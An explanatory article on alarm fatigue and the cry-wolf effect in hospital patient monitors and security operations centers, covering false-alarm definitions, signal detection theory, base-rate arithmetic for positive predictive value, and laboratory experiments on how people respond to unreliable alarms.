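# Alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect in hospitals and security operations centers

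## Alarms in hospitals and security operations centers, and what counts as a false one

Alarm fatigue is a loss of responsiveness in people who receive many alarms, most of which need no action. Nurses and doctors use the term for patient monitors. People who defend computer networks report the same problem and call it alert fatigue. The cry-wolf effect is the narrower tendency of people who have experienced false alarms to answer later alarms less often or more slowly. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor in serious hospital incidents involving alarms. Two years later, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* that there was still little empirical data to support the existence of alarm fatigue in hospitals.

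A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. A SOC has little in common with a hospital ward, but in both, a machine raises the alarm and a person decides whether to act on it.

### How a bedside monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor measures heart rate through electrodes on the skin and oxygen saturation (roughly, the share of the blood's oxygen-carrying capacity in use) through a light sensor on a finger or foot. A reading outside preset limits sets off an alarm, sometimes immediately and sometimes after a delay.

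*A Strategy to Reduce Critical Cardiorespiratory Alarms due to Intermittent Enteral Feeding* (Joshi, van Pul and colleagues, 2017) gives the exact alarm settings of a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns. The monitor averaged oxygen saturation over 10 seconds and raised an alarm if the average stayed below 80% for another 10 seconds, so a dip of a few seconds set off no alarm. The alarm for a slow heart had no such delay and sounded as soon as the rate fell below 80 beats a minute. The monitor calculated the rate from the last 12 intervals between beats, but switched to the last 4 once it dropped below 80. At that rate 12 beats take nine seconds and 4 beats take three, so the shorter average tracks a slowing heart more closely.

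*Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities*, a 2024 review of ward monitoring, lists other systems with quite different thresholds. Visi Mobile raises an alarm when saturation stays below 85% for a minute and a half. WARD 24/7 does so after an hour below 92%, five minutes below 85%, or one minute below 80%. A patient who spends two minutes at 84% therefore sets off Visi Mobile but not WARD 24/7. A longer delay prevents alarms for dips that correct themselves, but it also makes the alarm for a real dip later by the same amount of time.

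At the children's hospital where Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work, a physician chose one of four preset profiles of alarm limits according to the child's age, and a nurse needed a physician's order to change a limit. Alarms sounded at the bedside, and most also sent a text message to the nurse's phone with the room number and the word "monitor", but not the reason for the alarm. No technician screened the alarms centrally, so a nurse on the general ward, who typically had two to four patients, had to check on the child in person.

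The Dutch unit spread its alarms more widely, sending them to the patient's bed, the monitors at other beds, the central nursing station and nurses' handheld devices. Some units sort alarms by urgency first. *Predictive Monitoring of Critical Cardiorespiratory Alarms in Neonates Under Intensive Care* describes a unit where yellow and red alarms both appear at the bedside and the central post, but only red ones reach the nurse's handheld.

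### How a security operations center handles an alert

A SOC monitors records of events such as logins, network connections and programs starting. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioners' reports of large companies that take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. Detection tools check these events against rules, which may be signatures (patterns known from earlier attacks) or thresholds, such as a daily limit on how many internet addresses one machine looks up. Statistical and machine-learning models flag events that resemble past attacks or differ from normal activity. A central security information and event management (SIEM) system collects the resulting alerts, along with logs from across the organization, and combines related signals.

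People write much of this logic by hand. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. The practitioners described choosing which scenarios the SIEM should look for, studying normal traffic to set thresholds, and retuning both when there was too much noise. Some practitioners use "alert" for the output of a single tool and "alarm" for the output of the SIEM, while Ndichu and colleagues use "alert" for both.

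Junior analysts, known as tier 1, then triage the alerts, deciding whether each is worth passing on. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) reports that these analysts look at whether the alert concerns anything the SOC is supposed to protect, whether there are other alerts around it, what the affected machine has been doing, and whether any evidence points to a successful attack. They pass the remaining alerts to more experienced analysts in tiers 2 and 3, who investigate further. Most SOCs keep playbooks that lay out the steps, but Kersten and colleagues find that the process relies mainly on tacit knowledge and differs greatly between analysts.

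If the attack is real, somebody has to contain it, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reconstructs a case from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. At 3:42 in the morning on November 10, 2021, an attacker connected to a server through a misconfigured database. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server, then used it to scan outside machines and try 1,069 web logins. The episode produced 1,101 alerts, on a day when the center's network monitor produced 17,839 in all. Analysts blocked traffic to and from the server, confirmed that the download was malicious, and suspended related servers.

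That center also lets a router block some suspect addresses in real time, with no human involved. Alahmadi and colleagues report, however, that most SOCs avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt the business, because their detection tools raise so many false positives. Some SOCs cannot contain attacks themselves. An analyst at a firm that monitors other companies' networks told the researchers that the firm could notify customers but had no authority to cut off communications.

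### Hits, misses and two very different percentages

An alarm system that gives a yes-or-no answer has four possible outcomes. It can sound when the danger is real (a hit), stay silent when the danger is real (a miss), sound when there is no danger (a false alarm), or stay silent when there is none (a correct rejection). Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, works through an invented scanner that checks 10,100 pieces of air cargo for explosives:

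| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| No threat | 500 false alarms | 9,500 correct rejections | 10,000 |
| Total | 590 | 9,510 | 10,100 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, here 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. The false-alarm share is the share of alarms that are false, here 500 out of 590, or 85%. Its complement is the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that the danger is real when an alarm sounds, here 90 out of 590, or 15%. The base rate is how common the danger is among everything the system monitors, here 100 out of 10,100, or about 1%.

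The 5% and the 85% are both based on the same 500 mistakes. The first is their share of all harmless boxes, and the second is their share of all flagged boxes. The two figures are far apart because threats are rare. Cazares calls the false-positive rate the developer's view of the machine and PPV the operator's. The operator has to open the flagged boxes and finds nothing in 85 of every 100.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, use "false alarm rate" for what the paragraphs above call the false-positive rate. Cazares reserves "false alarm rate" for the number of false alarms per unit of time, area or distance. The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is a share of alarms, although they call it a false-positive rate in the text. Ndichu and colleagues' formula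 for the "false positive rate" gives the share of benign alerts that an analyst wrongly labels malicious.

Field studies also have a practical reason for usually reporting the false-alarm share. Calculating a false-positive rate requires a count of harmless events, and Cazares points out that such a count exists only when the system classifies separate items, as a cargo scanner does. A night of steady heartbeats can't be divided into a definite number of times when the monitor was correctly silent.

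### What makes an alarm false

Some alarms are technically wrong. A child kicks, the sensor slips, and the monitor reports a fall in oxygen that never happened. Others are correct but non-actionable, as when oxygen did fall but recovered without help. A single alarm limit can produce many alarms of both kinds. *A critical assessment of monitoring practices, patient deterioration, and alarm fatigue* describes this happening after 1999, when continuous oxygen monitoring spread from operating rooms and critical care to general wards along with its customary 90% limit. In an operating room, that limit gives an anesthesiologist time to act. On the wards, patients set off false alarms by moving about, and true but non-actionable ones when their breathing paused during sleep and resumed on its own.

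Bonafide and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" for this reason. They called an alarm valid if it correctly identified the patient's physical state, and they called a valid alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, to an intervention or a bedside consultation. In their intensive care recordings, 95.4% of the heart-rate alarms were valid and 1.0% were actionable. The false alarm rate was therefore about 5% if only technical errors count as false, and 99% if every alarm that required no action counts.

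Even "non-actionable" has a wide and a narrow sense. Bonafide and colleagues apply it to both invalid alarms and valid ones that needed no response. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, define a non-actionable alarm as one that correctly identifies the patient's condition, which excludes false alarms caused by a slipped sensor. The wide sense is more useful for studying fatigue because the nurse makes a wasted trip whether or not the alarm is valid.

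Security operations centers also get a kind of unwanted alarm called a benign trigger, an alert that correctly matches its rule but reflects activity the organization accepts. An analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues gave the example of rules that detect vulnerable versions of Java. The rules work perfectly, but they produce many alerts because many companies run old versions of Java on purpose. The analyst also described a customer that sells a piece of furniture called "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data. Each sale sets off an alert for an attack on the database. This case is on the border between a benign trigger and a plain error, because the text matches the rule but the rule describes the attack poorly.

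The share of alerts that count as false depends heavily on the definition. Yang and colleagues counted 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 and linked 0.01% of them to successful attacks. Another 27% came from failed attack attempts, 49% were benign triggers, and 24% they could not explain. If "false" means "not part of a successful attack", nearly 99.99% of the alerts were false. If it means "not malicious", the figure is between 49% and 73%, depending on what the unexplained alerts were. If it means that the tool made a mistake, the figure cannot be much above 24% and may be far lower. These alerts come from one research network that is unusually open to the internet, so the percentages may not carry over to a bank, though the figures there would probably also vary widely with the definition.

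The "99% false positives" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from one analyst's description of the alarms at one SOC, and the researchers conclude that most of these false positives are benign triggers. Better detection software alone would not remove them, because someone would still have to specify what the organization permits and update the software as that changes.

### Distrust, overload and tiredness

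In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm system. Compliance means acting as the alarm advises when it sounds. Reliance means refraining from action or checking while the alarm is silent. Instead of complying with an alarm or ignoring it, a person can also cross-check it, using other information to find out whether it is true before acting. Tier 1 analysts spend much of their day cross-checking alarms.

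The cry-wolf effect is a fall in compliance that people learn from experiencing false alarms. Psychological study of it goes back to the book *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984), which has chapters on the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, and attempts to restore credibility by explaining why earlier alarms were false. On this account, people comply less because they remember earlier false alarms, so a nurse who has made twenty wasted trips has reason to doubt the next alarm.

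Overload can occur even when analysts trust every alert. If 60 alerts arrive in an hour and each takes two minutes to check, an analyst can check only half of them in that time. Tiredness is a separate problem, because attention may decline over a long shift regardless of how many alarms sounded or how many were false.

Ndichu and colleagues measure overload as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and tiredness as the drop in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift. They say that alert fatigue emerges when either of these measures, or their false-positive rate, passes a limit that each site sets for itself. This definition may help a manager notice that something has gone wrong, but it is less useful for finding the cause, because it groups several conditions under one name and includes no direct measure of trust.

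Distrust, overload and tiredness should all slow responses, so a slow response alone doesn't show which one caused it, but each should produce a different pattern. Delays from distrust should increase with the share of past alarms that were false, and persist even when the nurse has time to spare. Delays from overload should increase with the number of alarms and other tasks per hour, and ease as soon as the queue clears. Delays from tiredness should increase with hours worked.

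Changes to alarm systems tend to alter several things at once, including the number of alarms and the share that are false. Shanmugham and colleagues put 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulated ward. Half used a monitor on its default settings, which produced 18 alarms, and half used one with settings adjusted to the patient, which produced 11. The first group addressed 69% of its alarms and the second 87%. Participants also reported less workload under the adjusted settings, and the researchers attribute the better response to the smaller number of alarms. But the seven alarms they removed were all non-actionable, so the actionable share rose from 8 in 18 to 8 in 11. The result could be explained equally well by participants learning to distrust the default monitor. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that varies the share of false alarms while holding the total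 number steady, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but very hard on a real ward.

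## Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms, and when ignoring them is rational

### Overlapping evidence and the alarm threshold

The measurement behind an alarm is rarely conclusive. The standard way to analyze this problem is signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals and psychologists then adopted. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain the problem with an illustrative test for glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure in the eye. In their example, pressures run from 0 to 40 in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones. A reading of 45 could come only from a diseased eye, but a reading of 25 could come from either. Any cutoff between 10 and 40 leaves some healthy eyes above it and some diseased eyes below it.

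The performance of such a detector depends on its sensitivity and its threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely readings scatter around their average). The threshold is the reading at which the alarm sounds. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010) point out in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* that sensitivity usually depends on the technology, which users can do little about, while users or manufacturers can easily change the threshold.

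The theory usually assumes that both distributions are bell-shaped, and in the simplest version they are equally wide. With a d′ of 3, the hit rate (the share of real dangers that set off the alarm) and the false-positive rate then rise and fall together:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless average | Hit rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 6.7% |
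| 3.0 | 50% | 0.13% |
| 4.3 | 10% | 0.001% |

Lowering the threshold from 3.0 to 1.5 nearly doubles the hits and multiplies the false alarms by about 50. Swets and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with mammograms. With a strict threshold, a radiologist might catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy women. With a lenient one, the figures might be 95% and 50%. Both pairs give a d′ between 1.6 and 1.7, so the lenient radiologist is no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue and has only lowered the threshold.

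The best place for the threshold depends on how common the danger is and on what is at stake. By a rule that Swets and colleagues trace to 1954, the threshold should be at the point where the height of the danger curve, divided by the height of the harmless curve, equals

(1 − p)/p × (stakes when there is no danger)/(stakes when there is danger)

Here p is the base rate. The stakes when there is danger are the gain from a hit plus the loss from a miss, and the stakes when there is none are the gain from correct silence plus the loss from a false alarm. The best threshold is stricter when danger is rare, because the first fraction is large, but more lenient when a miss would be disastrous, because the second fraction is small. If one event in 1,000 is dangerous and the stakes are 1,000 times higher for that event than for a safe one, the two fractions almost exactly cancel. The best threshold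 is then where the curves cross, at 1.5 in the table.

A designer who fears misses may be right to set the alarm threshold low. But the right threshold also depends on the harm false alarms do, which designers and buyers often leave out. Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning the false-positive rate, and that manufacturers complied. Pilots got so many false alarms that officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly.

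Letting operators set the threshold themselves only partly solves the problem. Botzer and colleagues describe a robust finding that people choose less extreme thresholds than the rule prescribes, so they set the threshold too low when a rare danger calls for a very high one. In the researchers' own experiments, people came closest to the best setting when they could see the predictive values each setting would produce.

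### From hit rate to positive predictive value

Suppose a system monitors N events. Let p be the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-positive rate. Then pN events are dangerous, and phN of them set off the alarm. The other (1 − p)N events are harmless, and (1 − p)fN of them set it off too. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the PPV:

PPV = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. It is easier to see what drives the result if one divides the true alarms by the false ones instead:

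PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × h/f

The left side is the odds of danger after an alarm, and p/(1 − p) is the odds before it, so an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by h/f. For the detector with a d′ of 3 and a threshold of 1.5, h/f is 93% divided by 6.7%, or 14. If the danger is present in one event in 1,000, an alarm raises the odds from 1:999 to 14:999, and the PPV is 1.4%. More than 98 of every 100 alarms are false, even though the detector is good and its threshold is the best possible for the stakes. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low PPV, because dangerous conditions are usually so rare.

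The formula implies that for half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate. Swets and colleagues cite an extreme case, a detector that had a hit rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% for plastic explosives in luggage. By one estimate, it would have produced 5 million false alarms for every true one, which implies a bomb in about one bag in 95 million.

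People tend to neglect the base rate when they judge such problems intuitively, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

### Axelsson's million records a day

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), the source of the disease example, applies the same arithmetic to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in 10 records, so 20 records are malicious and the base rate is 2 in 100,000. To count alarms, Axelsson treats every 10 records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them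 malicious.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | PPV if the detector catches every intrusion | PPV if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

Axelsson calculates the top row and the 2% figure, and the other entries follow from the same formula. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false-positive rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. The hit rate matters much less. Missing 30% of intrusions lowers the PPV in the top row by about eight percentage points, while a tenfold rise in the false-positive rate lowers it by 50.

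A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 is hard to reach. If the evidence from normal activity and from intrusions follows two equally wide bell curves, catching 70% of intrusions at that rate requires a d′ of about 4.8, meaning the curves' centers are about 4.8 standard deviations apart. Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of detectors from the 1990s and found that a few came close, but several had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions would probably not increase as fast. At a company that takes in 10 billion events a day, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 means 100,000 false alarms daily.

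The calculation depends on what counts as one event, and Axelsson acknowledges that his choice of 10 records avoids a difficult question. It also assumes two intrusions a day. At one a month, the base rate would be 60 times lower, and the false-positive rate would have to fall by the same factor to keep the same PPV.

This arithmetic doesn't show how many false alarms a person can tolerate. Axelsson assumes that the installation has a single security officer, who probably has other duties and can react to only a few alarms, especially if about half are false. He says nobody had run experiments on this question in intrusion detection, so he draws on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. These seem to him to show that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. In an earlier version, *The Base-Rate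 Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he states his belief that a low PPV would teach the officer to ignore alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate them all. Both versions list the PPV that an officer would tolerate as a question for future research.

The requirement of 1 in 100,000 therefore combines a sound calculation with a guess about how many false alarms people will tolerate, and the guess matters a lot. With perfect detection, an officer who needs half the alarms to be true can accept a false-positive rate of 1 in 50,000, while one who can work with one true alarm in ten can accept about 1 in 5,600, nine times as high.

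### Act, check or ignore

Decision theory gives a different kind of limit, namely the PPV below which responding does more harm than good. Let B be the loss that someone avoids by acting on a true alarm, after subtracting the cost of acting, and let C be the cost of acting on a false one. Compared with ignoring the alarm, acting on it brings an average gain of

PPV × B − (1 − PPV) × C

This is positive when PPV exceeds C/(B + C). If nobody can check the alarm first, it is rational to act on it when PPV is above that value and ignore it when PPV is below.

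People in several fields have arrived at the rule independently. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) describe the medical version in *The threshold model revisited*. A doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy person. Weather forecasters use the rule to decide when to issue a warning, and Roulston and Smith (2004) apply it to Aesop's villagers in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. In their example, the villagers' run up the hill costs $60 (six people for an hour at $10) and the wolf does $600 of damage (three sheep at $200). The villagers pay the $60 whether or not there is a wolf, so B is $540, C is $60, and the threshold is 10%. They should keep running even if nine cries in ten are false, but in the fable they give up after two or three.

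Nurses and security analysts can usually check an alarm before acting on it. Suppose a check always gives the right answer but reduces the gain by k. Someone who checks gains B when the alarm is true and avoids the loss C when it is false, so the average gain is PPV × B − k. Checking beats ignoring the alarm when PPV is above k/B. It beats acting at once when k is less than the expected loss from a mistaken action, (1 − PPV) × C, which means PPV is below 1 − k/C. Checking is therefore best when PPV is between k/B and 1 − k/C.

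To put numbers on this, suppose that isolating an infected computer avoids damage worth 100, isolating a healthy one costs 10 in lost work, and an analyst's check costs 1. Checking is then best between 1% and 90%:

| PPV | Average gain from acting at once | Average gain from checking first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −9.45 | −0.5 | Ignore |
| 5% | −4.5 | 4 | Check |
| 50% | 45 | 49 | Check |
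| 95% | 94.5 | 94 | Act |

An analyst who cannot check alarms should ignore every alarm with a PPV below 9.1%. A quick check lowers that limit to 1%, so an alarm that is false 95% of the time is well worth having. Checking is not worthwhile at any PPV if k exceeds BC/(B + C), which is about 9 here.

The lower limit depends only on the ratio of k to B. Of the heart-rate alarms that Bonafide and colleagues recorded in intensive care, 1.0% were actionable. At that rate, a nurse should check an alarm if responding to a real problem prevents more than 100 times as much harm as the check causes. That seems likely if the problem could be fatal and the check is a glance at the child, but less likely if the nurse has to leave another patient in the middle of a procedure.

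Real checks make mistakes, and Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived the corresponding limits for medical tests that are imperfect and may be risky. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, restate these limits in a form that can be used directly with the numbers above. If the check correctly identifies 90% of true alarms and 90% of false ones, it is worth making only when the probability that the alarm is real is between about 2% and 42%, rather than between 1% and 90%. Above 42%, the analyst does better to isolate the computer immediately, because the check would wrongly clear one real infection in ten.

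A follow-up check works well partly because the alarm has already raised the base rate. In Cazares's cargo example, a second scanner that examines only the 590 flagged boxes starts from a base rate of 15% instead of 1%. With a hit rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 4%, it flags 88 of the 90 real threats and 20 harmless boxes, for a PPV of 81%. It misses two threats, in addition to the 10 that the first scanner missed. Such calculations usually assume that the two tests err independently, but Böttcher and Felder warn that in practice the results may be correlated. For example, an analyst who checks an alert against the same misleading log entry that triggered it gains no new evidence.

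The theory also implies that when alarms have the same PPV, consequences and other evidence, people should respond to all of them or none. Manzey and colleagues contrast this policy with probability matching, in which a person who expects 80% of alarms to be true responds to about 80% of them. If ignoring a true alarm is as harmful as responding to a false one, responding to every alarm is better than matching, because it is right 80% of the time, while responding to a random 80% of alarms is right only 68% of the time.

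### Why false alarms and misses should have different effects

The same reasoning underlies Meyer's theory of compliance and reliance. Once an alarm has sounded, the only property of the system that matters to the decision is its PPV. While the alarm is silent, what matters is the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that there is no danger given that there is no alarm. False alarms lower the PPV and misses lower the NPV, so Meyer predicted that false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses would reduce only reliance.

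When a danger is rare, the absence of an alarm usually means there is no danger. In the cargo example, 10 of the 9,510 boxes that set off no alarm hold explosives, so the NPV is 99.9%. Even a broken scanner that never sounded would have an NPV of 99%, because 99% of the boxes are harmless. With the costs in the computer example, where a check is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 1%, an operator would be right not to check boxes that set off no alarm.

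Lowering an alarm's threshold should therefore give people more reason to relax while it is silent, because it misses fewer dangers, and less reason to respond when it sounds, because it gives more false alarms. In practice, the two effects may not be fully separate. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) found in one laboratory test that a low PPV, meaning that only a small share of alarms were real, also made people rely less on the alarm's silence.

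### What the theory leaves out

The formulas require a known PPV, but operators usually have to learn it from experience, and when dangers are rare they have very little to learn from. If 2% of alarms are true, there is a 36% chance that 50 alarms in a row will all be false. An analyst who has seen only false alarms would need to see about 300 of them to conclude with 95% confidence that the PPV is below 1%, the threshold for ignoring alarms in the example above. Someone who starts ignoring alarms after 20 or 30 false ones is acting on too little evidence, and is less likely to discover the mistake because they have stopped checking.

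The PPV can also change. Roulston and Smith suggest that compliance may depend on recent false alarms, which would make people slow to notice when an alarm had become more or less reliable. In security, an attacker may exploit this. Axelsson mentions long-standing advice that a burglar should tackle an electronic alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms and more likely to be lax.

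If people do respond less to unreliable alarms, the designer's best threshold changes too. The 1954 rule is based on the assumption that someone acts on every alarm. Roulston and Smith instead make the simple assumption that the share of people who heed a warning equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. They also assume that all forecast probabilities are equally common. When protection costs very little compared with the possible loss, the forecaster should warn a fully compliant public at almost any probability. If compliance varies as Roulston and Smith assume, the forecaster should wait until the probability reaches about 58%. The gain from raising the threshold is much smaller, below 5% of expected costs, when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the real relationship between false alarms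 and compliance is poorly understood, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

B and C may also differ between the organization and the person who answers the alarm. A nurse may face an inquiry for ignoring a true alarm but not for responding to a false one, and so has reason to respond even when the PPV is below the hospital's own threshold. An analyst who may get into trouble for disconnecting a busy server has the opposite incentive. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing misses than false alarms, and Djulbegovic and colleagues adjust the medical rule for such personal values. In their version, a patient who gives twice as much weight to a treatment's harms needs twice the probability of disease before accepting it.

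Organizations seldom write these values down. Swets and colleagues observe that no court has ever said how many harmless people a hospital should detain to prevent the discharge of one violent patient. But any consistent policy implies an answer. A hospital that requires staff to respond fully, without checking first, to alarms with a PPV of 1% is behaving as if the benefit of acting on a true alarm were at least 99 times the harm of acting on a false one.

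Finally, the cost of a check, k, is rarely constant. Manzey and colleagues point out that checking takes time away from other tasks, so k depends on what else the person could be doing. In the computer example, if k rises from 1 to 3 during a busy hour, the range in which checking is best narrows from 1%–90% to 3%–70%. An analyst may therefore be right to check a 2% alarm on a quiet night and ignore the same alarm on a busy afternoon, even if their trust in the alarm hasn't changed. People can also fit only a limited number of checks into a shift, even when each one is worthwhile.

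Checking an alert can do harm by delaying the response, even when the analyst has nothing else to do. If a real attack does an extra 20 units of damage while the analyst investigates, checking is best only when the probability of a real attack is between 1.25% and 30%. Above 30%, the analyst should isolate the computer first and investigate afterward, even though most of these isolations may be mistakes.

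## Laboratory experiments on how people answer unreliable alarms

In a laboratory, researchers can set the share of alarms that are false, set the penalty for each mistake, and record every response. In most experiments on unreliable alarms, volunteers, usually students, work at something that needs constant attention, such as keeping a drifting cursor on a target with a joystick. Occasionally, an alarm signals a problem in another task. Responding takes time away from the main task, so participants have a reason not to answer every alarm.

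### Alarms that nobody can check

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, set out to show that the cry-wolf effect exists and to measure its size. They sounded alarms while 138 undergraduates worked on a mentally demanding task that also required skilled hand movements. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, depending on the group. The sounds came from civilian aircraft cockpits, and green, yellow or red lights showed how urgent each alarm was. About 90% of the participants used probability matching, which means the share of alarms they answered was roughly the share that were true. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none. Matching is a cry-wolf effect because people answer fewer alarms when fewer are true. It usually leads to more mistakes than answering every alarm when most are true, or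 none when most are false.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how fast people responded to warnings while doing a background tracking task. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and quick responses. According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick when the PPV was 39% or higher and slow when it was 25%, the lowest value tested. At middle-to-low PPVs, the response times formed a fast cluster and a slow one, so almost nobody's response time would have been close to the average.

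Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal for the payoffs. Participants who were slow to answer a doubtful warning were probably protecting their tracking score rather than failing to notice the warning. A larger bonus for speed should make quick responses worthwhile at a lower PPV, so the figures of 39% and 25% are not general limits of human patience. Participants responded promptly even when 61% of alarms were false, which also counts against Axelsson's belief that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

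Manzey and colleagues ran the most informative series, four experiments with 256 participants in all. In the first, 56 students played the operator of a chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm system inspected about six containers of finished product a minute. When the system judged a container faulty, a red light came on and the participant had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. In every condition, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the base rate of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, which raised the PPV from 10% to 90%.

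Participants learned how reliable the alarm was by practicing on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then seeing a table of the alarm's actual record. A correct decision about a container earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and a correct order for chemicals earned 1.5. The points determined a bonus of up to €8 on top of a basic payment of €7. Since both kinds of mistake lost the same number of points, the rule from decision theory puts the threshold at a PPV of 50%. Below that, participants would score best by ignoring every alarm.

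The table shows what they did in the second of two 13-minute blocks. The number of alarms follows from the base rate and the system's two error rates.

| PPV | Alarms per 100 containers | Ignored over 90% of alarms | Answered some | Answered at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 | 7 people | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | 47 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 53 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 70% | 62 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 72 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

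Of the 35 people whose alarms were correct at most half the time (a PPV of 50% or less), 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms. Overload cannot explain this, because the group that ignored the most alarms also received the fewest. The experiment therefore separates the effect of distrust from that of overload, which comparisons of monitor settings on a ward usually cannot do.

Ignoring alarms was also mostly the right decision. The 12 people who did so at a PPV of 10% or 30% were following the best available policy. The four who did so at 50% lost nothing, since they would have been right half the time either way, and they had more time for orders. Those who kept answering acted against their own interests. Manzey and colleagues think these participants were reluctant to ignore an alarm and answered some as a compromise. Similarly, participants in Meyer's (2001) *Effects of warning validity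 and proximity on responses to warnings* partly adjusted to how valid a warning was but kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment.

Few people in this experiment matched their response rate to the PPV, although the group averages look like probability matching. In the group with a PPV of 30%, five people ignored nearly everything, five answered 47% of alarms on average, and one answered nearly everything. Together they answered about 30%, the rate that perfect matching would produce. In the other groups, people with mixed strategies answered clearly more alarms than were true, for example 66% when the PPV was 50%. A hospital or SOC that recorded only an average response rate of 30% couldn't tell whether all its staff answer some alarms, or a few answer everything and many answer almost nothing.

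For alarms that nobody can check, Manzey and colleagues conclude that designers may as well automate the response if the PPV is above 50%, because people will obey nearly every alarm anyway. If the PPV is lower and a miss would be disastrous, they recommend that the organization order its staff to respond to every alarm, as airlines do with the cockpit system that warns of collisions. The 50% threshold depends on the equal stakes in the experiment, so a company whose automatic response could shut down its own servers would need a different one.

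### What a quick check changes

In their second experiment, with 80 new students, Manzey and colleagues let participants cross-check the alarm. A participant could open a menu, select the container, and see an image that always correctly showed whether the product was good. The check took about eight seconds, during which the participant could not order chemicals.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In the groups with a PPV of 10% or 30%, nobody ignored more than 90% of alarms, and only two of the 32 people ignored more than half in the second block. Checking was the most common response at every PPV up to 70%. People made the correct decision on 98% of alarms when the PPV was 10%, and on 95% when it was 30%. Ignoring every alarm would have been correct 90% and 70% of the time, respectively.

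At a PPV of 70%, people made the correct decision on 82% of alarms. At a PPV of 90%, they did so on 87%, slightly below the 90% they would have achieved by obeying every alarm without checking. People with the more reliable alarms checked less, so they sent more good containers for rework.

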